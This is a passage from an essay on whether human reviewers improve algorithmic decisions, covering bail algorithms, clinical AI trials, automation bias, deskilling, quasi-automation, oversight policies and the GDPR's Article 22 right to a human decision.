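Bail hearings come closer to a test. A judge has to predict whether an arrested person would return to court and stay out of trouble if released, and in many American courts the judge sees an algorithm's prediction first. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) for the finding that such algorithms can substantially outperform a judge working alone.

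All of this research has missing outcomes, as the bank does for the applicants it refuses. Researchers cannot see how people kept in jail would have behaved if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Angelova and colleagues estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, using cases from a large mid-Atlantic city where cases reach judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release many of the kinds of people whom strict judges jail, so the researchers could base their estimates on the lenient judges' cases. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a strict judge would look like a good forecaster merely for jailing more people.

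The judges' overrides raised misconduct before trial by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, nine in ten judges did worse than it and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random. Results from other fields are mixed too. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires, and another in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

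In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge's bail decisions were better than an algorithm's recommendations. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates risk scores from age and criminal history. A further formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature. The judge received the recommendation in a random subset of hearings. The interim data cover 1,891 cases.

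Randomisation helps with the missing outcomes. Because chance decided which hearings came with a recommendation, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well if released. Nobody knows that share, but it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, so they can tell whether the advice changed the judge's error rate without knowing the rate itself. The algorithm never decided alone in the trial, so the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits when comparing its decisions with the judge's.

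The advice made no difference to the judge's error rate. When the judge had not seen the recommendation, the decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Always following the recommendation would have produced more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime than the judge made, with or without advice. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. The researchers also found that replacing the judge with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, would have made the decisions worse. Dane County was therefore right to keep its judge, though the judge would apparently have done as well without the recommendations.

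The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the hearings without advice, the algorithm would have recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. An algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge does and still make worse decisions because its cut-off for recommending bail is too low. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed, so their comparison shows whether judges or the algorithm predict risk better. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept the existing cut-off, which shows how the county would fare if it let the algorithm decide as currently set.

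*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### The average over many experiments

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured a person alone, a machine alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output.

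The experiments used different scales, so their results were combined using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. People with machines did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or machines alone, whichever scored higher (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison is slightly too strict, because the higher of two measured scores is, on average, raised a little by luck.

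The result depended on whether the person or the machine was better, which matters more for the rule than the average does. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one experiment show how this happens. The machine was right 73% of the time in both. People classifying bird pictures were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the machine. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine, four points below the machine alone. The value of *e* was the same in both tasks, and only people's skill at spotting the machine's errors differed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves.

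Most of these experiments predate generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to search for the papers and extract the numbers. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

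The second figure is based on only 171 results, since few experimenters tested the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the automated work, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread designs. The margins of error also overlap, and the experiments involved different tasks, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 does not prove that reviewers do more damage as machines improve. Still, the same pattern appeared with different technology and in an almost completely new set of studies.

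### Doctors with machines

Medicine has produced most of the recent randomised trials, and several of them also tested the machine alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

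In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) suspected that the doctors needed a better way of working with the model. They built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed. In a trial with 70 clinicians, average scores rose from 75% with ordinary reference tools to 82% when the clinician answered first and 85% when the AI answered first. The model alone scored 87% or 90% (the results section and the abstract differ), but this was based on only 30 responses, and the difference from the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. The trial therefore shows that better design helps doctors, but it cannot settle whether doctors improve on the model's own diagnoses.

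In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, most of them nephrologists in France. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's first three. Clinicians without AI were correct 37.2% of the time. Those who could revise their answers after seeing GPT-5's suggestions were correct 57.5% of the time, and GPT-5 alone was correct 77.1% of the time.

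Their breakdown shows that the clinicians lost the 20 points mainly by trusting GPT-5 too little. In 178 responses, the clinician started with a wrong answer and GPT-5 had the right one. The clinicians corrected 85 of these and stayed wrong in the other 93. Of the 69 responses that started out right, only one turned wrong after a wrong suggestion.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine |
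|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird pictures, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4, 2024 trial, in Sánchez | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis with a customised GPT-4, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% or 90% | 82% to 85% |
| Kidney cases with GPT-5, Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |

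The rows use different scoring, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The three medical trials also used written cases, in which someone had already collected and ordered the relevant facts. This format suits a language model, and it doesn't test much of a doctor's work, which is getting those facts from a patient who may leave out the important one.

Trials with real patients seldom include a machine working alone. The largest recent trial is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring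 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

In a cancer screening trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and was equally good at clearing healthy women. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it), and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. This is strong evidence that a machine can improve people's decisions in ordinary practice. But a radiologist looked at every image, so the trial doesn't show what the radiologists added to the machine's performance.

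Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did make that comparison. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. The radiologist may well have improved detection, but the margins of error overlap, and these figures don't cover false alarms. Machines already detect some eye disease without a specialist checking each result. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous program detected 87.2% of cases of retinopathy, a form of eye damage, and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it.

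Better clinical decisions may not improve patients' health. In a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health, an AI system read each clinician's notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes, and the clinician chose whether to act on them. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that reviewers who did not know which clinicians had the AI rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because failures were so rare, even a trial of 9,691 patients could have missed a small benefit. The result is still a reason for caution about the written-case trials, which measure diagnosis but not patients' outcomes.

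### Choosing which cases people see

In the arithmetic above, the officer reviews every application, which is a poor use of her time. Suppose the program errs in 10% of cases but can flag the 10% of its answers with the lowest confidence, and that these contain half its errors. If she reviews only those, with the same skill as before, the overall error rate is 8.25%, compared with 10.5% when she reviewed everything. Her review now reduces errors because the program is wrong in half the cases she sees.

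A model's low confidence can sometimes identify the questions it is likely to get wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance.

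What reviewers see may affect how well they decide. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked factual claims with different kinds of help from a model, again where its confidence was low. Those who saw only the model's search results and the evidence it had gathered were right on 79.3% of the claims it had judged correctly, against 61.5% for people with no such help. They did no worse where the model was wrong. Showing people the model's verdict or reasoning helped more when it was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. A bank could show the loan officer the roofer's irregular deposits and hold back the score until she had formed a view.

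Vaccaro and colleagues also found in their 2026 analysis that people and AI together did better in studies where they handled different parts of a task. They treat this as an idea to test in future experiments because the studies differed in many other ways.

If people review only the doubtful cases, the machine decides the rest, which the Vienna Manifesto, read literally, forbids. In the Swedish screening programme, a radiologist read every image and the machine's score determined which ones got a second reader, a compromise the signatories could accept. This saved less labour than full delegation would, and as the machine improves, defenders of the Manifesto's rule will have to show that the remaining reader still corrects more errors than she introduces.

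### What the average leaves out

An error rate gives every mistake the same weight. In the example where the program errs 10% of the time, the loan officer corrects 4 errors per 100 applications and creates 4.5. If the errors she corrects are on average more than about 1.13 times as serious as the ones she creates, her review does more good than harm. A reviewer who caught only disastrous errors could be worth keeping even if she made many small ones.

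The same argument can count against the reviewer, who might fix trivial errors and introduce grave ones. So the weights given to different errors need evidence too. Angelova and colleagues repeated their bail analysis using a measure of the social cost of different kinds of misconduct and found similar results. People also disagree about the weights, as the bank and the roofer would.

People may also know things that are missing from the data. The officer might learn that the roofer has just signed a year's contract with a builder, which the form has no box for. The bail study supports this argument, but only for a minority of judges. The best judges used the recorded information in much the same way as the others but differed in what else they considered. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave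 more weight to demographic factors such as race. Letting people use information the machine lacks therefore also lets them act on their prejudices. The better judges would also be hard to identify from their CVs, since they resembled the others in experience and politics and differed mainly in being less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Jason Collins argues against human deciders in *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire published in Behavioral Scientist. He writes as though algorithms had always made the decisions and companies were now rushing to replace them with people. He suggests that people should first meet the standards we set for machines, and that they would fall short on bias, consistency and explanation. Loan officers, for example, fall for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely. When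 pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.63, where perfect consistency would give 1.

The joke is a fair reply to anyone who would ban a machine for a fault without asking whether its human replacement has the same fault, but it goes too far as a guide to policy. Collins claims that it is hard to find fields where people are clearly the better choice, but the Dane County judge outperformed the available algorithm. Consistency isn't always good either, because a program that misreads irregular incomes will make the same mistake with every self-employed applicant, whereas the roofer might get a different answer from another officer.

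Collins also wants institutions to compare human decisions with the machine's. A bank could start by recording every time a loan officer overrides its lending program. When she lends against the program's advice, the bank eventually finds out whether she was right. To check her refusals too, it would have to lend to a few of the people she wanted to turn away.

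## When does advice from a machine become the decision?

A bank that uses its program for decision support officially leaves each decision to a loan officer. But it can gradually come to delegate those decisions to the program without changing a single rule. The officer still signs every letter, even though the score determines the decision in it. The program reduces the file to a number, and that number becomes the decision unless the officer objects. Objecting takes time and exposes her to blame, and after some years she may no longer know enough to object. Researchers have good evidence for some of these stages and much less for others.

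### From a file to a number

The roofer's file might contain three years of accounts, his bank statements and a letter from a builder. The officer needs perhaps twenty minutes to read it, but only a second to read a score of 41. If the program ignored the builder's letter, she will find out only by going back to the file, and she would have no reason to do that from the score alone.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for security flaws in software, summarises how psychologists classify the mistakes people make when they rely on machines. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Telling the officer to be careful does little to prevent errors of omission, because nothing on her screen prompts her to look for a problem.

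Some systems also determine which cases reach a person. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, describes how Facebook handled complaints about posts. An algorithm took account of how many users had complained, how urgent the complaint seemed, whether the press had picked up the story, and whether the complaint came from a privileged source such as a judge. Some posts then went to a human moderator. She could reach a different conclusion from the algorithm's about a post she saw, but had no say over posts that never reached her.

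### Following the score

Once the score is on the screen, accepting it is the easiest thing to do. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) describes an early demonstration of automation bias at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A robot guided volunteers to a room, and the researchers then staged a fire alarm with smoke. All 26 volunteers followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. They may have assumed that the robot was built for emergencies, and they had little time to think. People who review decisions for a living usually have more time and more training.

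In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

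That is a large drop, but the physicians did not simply copy the machine. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the physicians given bad advice on the other three still got about 62% of those right. The trial, a preprint, also had no group working without advice, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes an earlier simulation in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without advice. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

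*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The less experienced physicians lost much of that improvement when the models' answers were biased, and having the models reason at greater length did not restore it.

Advice can also change a person's own opinion, which they would need in order to disagree with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which people wrote with help from a chatbot. Both the views in their text and their own views shifted towards those the chatbot suggested.

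Other evidence suggests that automation bias depends heavily on who does the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where workers try to finish many tasks quickly and have no stake in the answers. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing their own kind of work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found only weak effects. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary practice, researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though some doctors may still have made occasional errors by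 following the chatbot.

A loan officer has expertise and is doing her own job, so she resembles the doctors. But if the bank pays her to clear sixty files a day, she shares some incentives with the Mechanical Turk workers.

### What it costs to disagree

Suppose that agreeing with the program takes one click, while departing from it takes a ten-minute note to a manager. The officer has to weigh that note, and the chance of blame, against her belief that the program is wrong about the roofer. Let *p* be the probability she gives to its being wrong. Let *F* be the blame she expects if she follows a wrong score, *O* the blame for a wrong override, and *T* the trouble of writing the note, all on one scale. If she considers only her own interests, she overrides when

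*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *O* + *T*

which means that *p* has to exceed (*O* + *T*) / (*O* + *F*).

With equal blame and no note, she overrides whenever she thinks the program is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings three times the blame (*O* = 3, *F* = 1), she needs to be 75% sure the program is wrong. If she also has to write a note, which counts as 0.4 against overriding on the same scale, she needs to be 85% sure. She would then sign a refusal even if she thought it had an 80% chance of being wrong.

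The roofer's position is even worse. If she lends to him against the score and he defaults, the bank will see the loss and her name beside it. If she follows a mistaken refusal, nobody will ever learn that he would have repaid, so *F* is close to zero. Then no degree of certainty makes overriding the refusal worthwhile for her. The same incentives make it easy for her to turn an approval into a refusal, because nobody will discover that mistake either. Her review would catch some bad loans but would not help applicants who were wrongly refused.

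This model of her incentives leaves out conscience, which keeps many officials honest. Direct evidence on the disadvantages of disagreeing with the machine comes mostly from descriptions of workplaces. Wagner looked at border police who receive a program's estimate, based on passenger records and social media, that a traveller belongs to some group of criminals. They may in theory ignore the tip, but people familiar with the practice told Wagner that officers were very unlikely to do so. The EU's border agency put the average time for deciding whether a traveller is legitimate at 12 seconds. Police forces also use the resulting searches to test the program, so an officer who skips one spoils the test. The law holds the officer, not the software's developers, liable for mistakes.

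Drivers of partly automated cars have even less opportunity to disagree. Research that Wagner cites found that drivers needed about 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A driver with three seconds to prevent a collision is present but can't do much.

### When practice lapses

If the officer accepts the score for long enough, she may lose the ability to judge a file without it. The best-known recent evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for detecting polyps in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before the system arrived with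 those without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Because the study was observational, something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Examinations *with* AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload might explain both falls. The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand saw the largest drops, as would happen if some of those rates had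 been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

The researchers answered some of these objections. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They also argued that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time, so a general drift was an unlikely explanation. But if so, the doctors are also unlikely to have lost skill by using the AI. The researchers' suggestion that the doctors had become less focused and less motivated when the AI was off fits better. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

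A later Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. That final figure was not significantly different from the first after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

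The Norwegian trial was planned in advance and covered more examinations, but it also lacked random assignment, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. Its margins of error are wide enough to include a modest loss of skill among the experienced doctors. Together, the two studies make a large, rapid loss of skill doubtful, but a small one remains possible. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also called that study's results reassuring. None of the doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had learned the work with the machine from the start. If a bank hires its next loan officers after the program arrives, those reviewers will have no earlier practice to rely on.

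### Rubber stamps

Wagner calls the end of this process "quasi-automation", where an organisation includes a person in an otherwise automated system as little more than a rubber stamp. He points out that legal limits on fully automated decisions may then not apply, because a person has formally made the decision. The EU's highest court later dealt with part of this problem in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

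Wagner proposes seven ways to recognise quasi-automation. It is more likely when the operator has little time, poor qualifications or little support for the task, and when she bears heavy liability if the system fails. It is also more likely when she must adapt to the system instead of the system serving her, or when she lacks relevant information. She also needs the authority to change the result, and should use it regularly. If she disagrees "only very rarely", he thinks her agency is very probably insufficient.

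Most of these criteria are easy to apply to the bank. Someone can time the officer, look at her training, and check whether the roofer's accounts are on her screen. The liability criterion needs more care, because surgeons bear heavy liability and also have real control. Liability is suspicious when it comes without control, which is how Wagner uses the criterion elsewhere in his paper.

His last criterion is the weakest, because the override rate alone cannot show whether a review is real. Suppose the program decides 1,000 applications and gets 20 wrong. One officer reads every file and overrides exactly those 20. Another overrides 20 files picked at random. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the first leaves no errors, while the second can expect to leave about 39, because nearly all her overrides change correct decisions to wrong ones. An officer who never opened a file would have an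 override rate of zero and leave 20 errors, fewer than the officer who picked at random.

Frequent agreement doesn't prove deference either. The Dane County judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation about three quarters of the time when the judge saw it, and almost as often in the hearings without advice.

It also matters whether each change corrects a mistake or introduces one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they moved across a 25% threshold to the AI's side 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. The total of 67 doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. Similarly, a bank that rewarded its officers for meeting an override target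 would not learn whether the overrides improved decisions, and would probably encourage officers to choose files to override at random.

### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and finds two flaws. The policies assume that people can do this, but the evidence suggests they cannot. The policies also promise a safeguard that doesn't work, which lends legitimacy to faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them.

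"Cannot" is a little strong, since the physicians in Pakistan seem to have resisted much of the bad advice and the Dane County judge outperformed the algorithm. But Green's argument holds even if some reviewers succeed, because legislators have written the safeguard into law without finding out whether it works. It is also odd for an agency to buy a machine because it is supposed to make fewer mistakes than a person, and then appoint a person to catch its mistakes.

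A Michigan program called MIDAS, which the state used to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, illustrates his concern about legitimacy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the program sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, accused those who failed to reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. An error rate of 44% is clearly better than 93%, though the reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with. But a reviewer who signs accusations that are wrong almost half the time gives them more authority than they deserve.

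Green wants to replace reliance on individual reviewers with oversight by institutions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification democratically. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, and it could stop a program like MIDAS before it accused anyone. It would do less for a person harmed by an approved program's mistake. The roofer would still need someone at the bank with the power to look at his file, so Green's proposal works better as a condition on individual review than as a substitute for it.

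### Why the person is there

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely specify what a reviewer's job is, which makes it hard to tell whether she is doing it. They distinguish nine roles that a person might have. They also describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker makes this mistake by adding a person to handle the unusual cases that an algorithm handles badly, without considering how the person and the machine will affect each other. The combination can end up with the person's slowness and the machine's rigidity.

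| Role | The person's purpose | What this could mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, allow for circumstances, counter bias | The officer notices that the program misread the roofer's irregular deposits |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | She assesses files by hand when the program breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | She explains the refusal to the roofer |
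| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the affected person | She meets him and hears him out |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Her name is on the letter |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something, or represent human values | The bank can advertise that a person sees every application |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Refusals wait until she has had time to look |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | She keeps her job |
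| Interface | Connect people with the system | She enters his figures and tells him the result |

Some of these roles require only a signature. If the bank wants someone to blame, or wants to advertise that a person is involved, an officer who approves every score is enough. An officer whose role is to correct errors needs time, information and skill, and the bank can test her by counting errors. That would be the wrong test for an officer whose role is to hear the roofer out, because she could do that well without changing the bank's error rate.

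This partly answers Green, since a reviewer who corrects few errors may still be useful for another reason. But the bank should then state that reason. If it tells applicants that the officer is there to catch mistakes when she is really there to take the blame, it gives them the false reassurance that Green objects to.

### Keeping advice as advice

The more constructive reply to Green is to design the work so that the officer can exercise judgement. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, using lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Researchers have tested several possible measures, and most have drawbacks.

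The bank could make the officer record her own view before it shows her the score. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which such a delay reduced over-reliance. The delay also makes people slower to accept good advice. In the French kidney trial, clinicians answered before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, and they often kept a wrong diagnosis when the model had the right one. Clinicians using the customised GPT-4 scored slightly lower when they answered first. The delay therefore suits a machine that makes frequent or grave mistakes better than one that is nearly always right. The bank also loses the labour savings it hoped for, because the officer has to read the whole file.

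More time may help, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned right answers for the AI's wrong ones in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, although their mistakes seemed to be larger under pressure. The comparisons were simple and the sample was small. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case on average, and bad advice still lowered their scores. Even so, an officer cannot check a set of accounts in 12 seconds, so some minimum time is necessary. At 12 minutes a file, she can review 40 applications in an eight-hour day.

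Access to the evidence is useful when it makes checking easier than redoing the whole task. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier in this way, but can otherwise increase it. This fits the fact-checking experiment, in which a model's wrong verdicts misled people but its evidence alone did not. The display's accuracy also matters. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Crootof and colleagues recount, the instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and nothing showed whether water covered the reactor core. The operators had full authority to act, but they then took steps that uncovered the core.

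People can't really review a machine's advice unless they have the authority to depart from it, but most of the judges in the bail study made worse decisions when they used that authority. A bank could at least stop making it harder for officers to disagree with the score than to agree with it. It could ask for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the officer accepted the score, and check some refusals as carefully as it checks defaults. This would take staff time, and checking refusals would also require trial loans.

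A more technical measure is to warn the operator when a piece of advice looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians, who received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 with planted errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Three extra models must assess every case, but this costs little compared with a doctor's time. However, the physicians may have improved by following the traffic light instead of thinking harder. If so, their decisions got better but depended more on the machines,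 and the light would still be green for an error that all the models shared.

Both of these trials used planted errors to measure how people respond to bad advice, and a bank could do the same in an audit. It would add old or invented applications with scores it knew to be wrong, and check whether the officer noticed. It would also need files with scores it knew to be right, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The main drawback is time. If the officer catches around 40% of errors, the bank needs about 90 planted ones to measure that rate to within plus or minus ten points. With one planted file in every 50, and 40 files a day, that takes more than five months. Planting too many errors might teach her to distrust a good program. No real applicant should receive a letter based on a planted error.

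Finally, the bank could withhold the score in a random sample of cases. The researchers in Dane County did this to measure how much the advice was changing the judge's decisions, which they could not have learned by counting overrides. Withholding the score does little harm in lending, but withholding AI in breast screening would do serious harm. Based on the figures from the Swedish trial, radiologists would miss about seven more of every 100 cancers among the women screened without it.

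Withholding advice should also keep people in practice, but that may not be enough to protect their skills. Doctors at the Polish clinics were still doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI in the months when detection fell. If AI caused the fall, regular practice without it did not prevent it.

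## Can a person demand that a human decide?

A bank can adopt all these measures one year and drop them the next, and the roofer has no say. Several legal systems therefore turn the non-delegation rule into a right that affected people can enforce. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three forms of this right. In the first, people may contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer. In the second, they may opt out in advance, so that a human decides from the start. In the third, the law excludes machines from a whole class of decisions, whether or not anyone objects.

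According to the paper, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed a right to a human decision in ethics guidelines, which nobody can enforce in court. Enforceable laws are fewer and narrower in scope.

### From a French statute to Article 22

France wrote the rule into law in January 1978, in its act on computing, files and freedoms. A court could not base a ruling that assessed someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. A government office or a company could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for its decision. The act also let people learn and contest the information and reasoning behind computer results used against them.

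In 1995 an EU directive required every member state to adopt a similar rule, but *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) reports that hardly anyone ever applied it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank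 that refuses loans automatically on its website but lets customers phone and have a human reconsider.

A "right not to be subject to" something could mean a right to object or an outright ban. If it were only a right to object, the bank could automate its refusals until somebody complained, whereas under a ban it would need an exception before automating them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the question as unsettled, but the EU Court of Justice called the article a prohibition in principle in a 2023 judgment on credit scores.

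In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the article's contract exception easier to use, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Regulators have read "necessary" strictly, so a bank has trouble justifying an automated refusal if an officer could have handled the application. Under the proposal, it would not matter whether an officer could have done so.

EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early draft by the Council, where the member states negotiate, because it dropped this change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). By May the change was back, at least in the preamble to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) draft. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but that position may differ from the May draft. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026)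 reports that Parliament should settle its own position in February. Parliament and the Council then have to negotiate, so for now the 2018 wording applies.

### When a score counts as the decision

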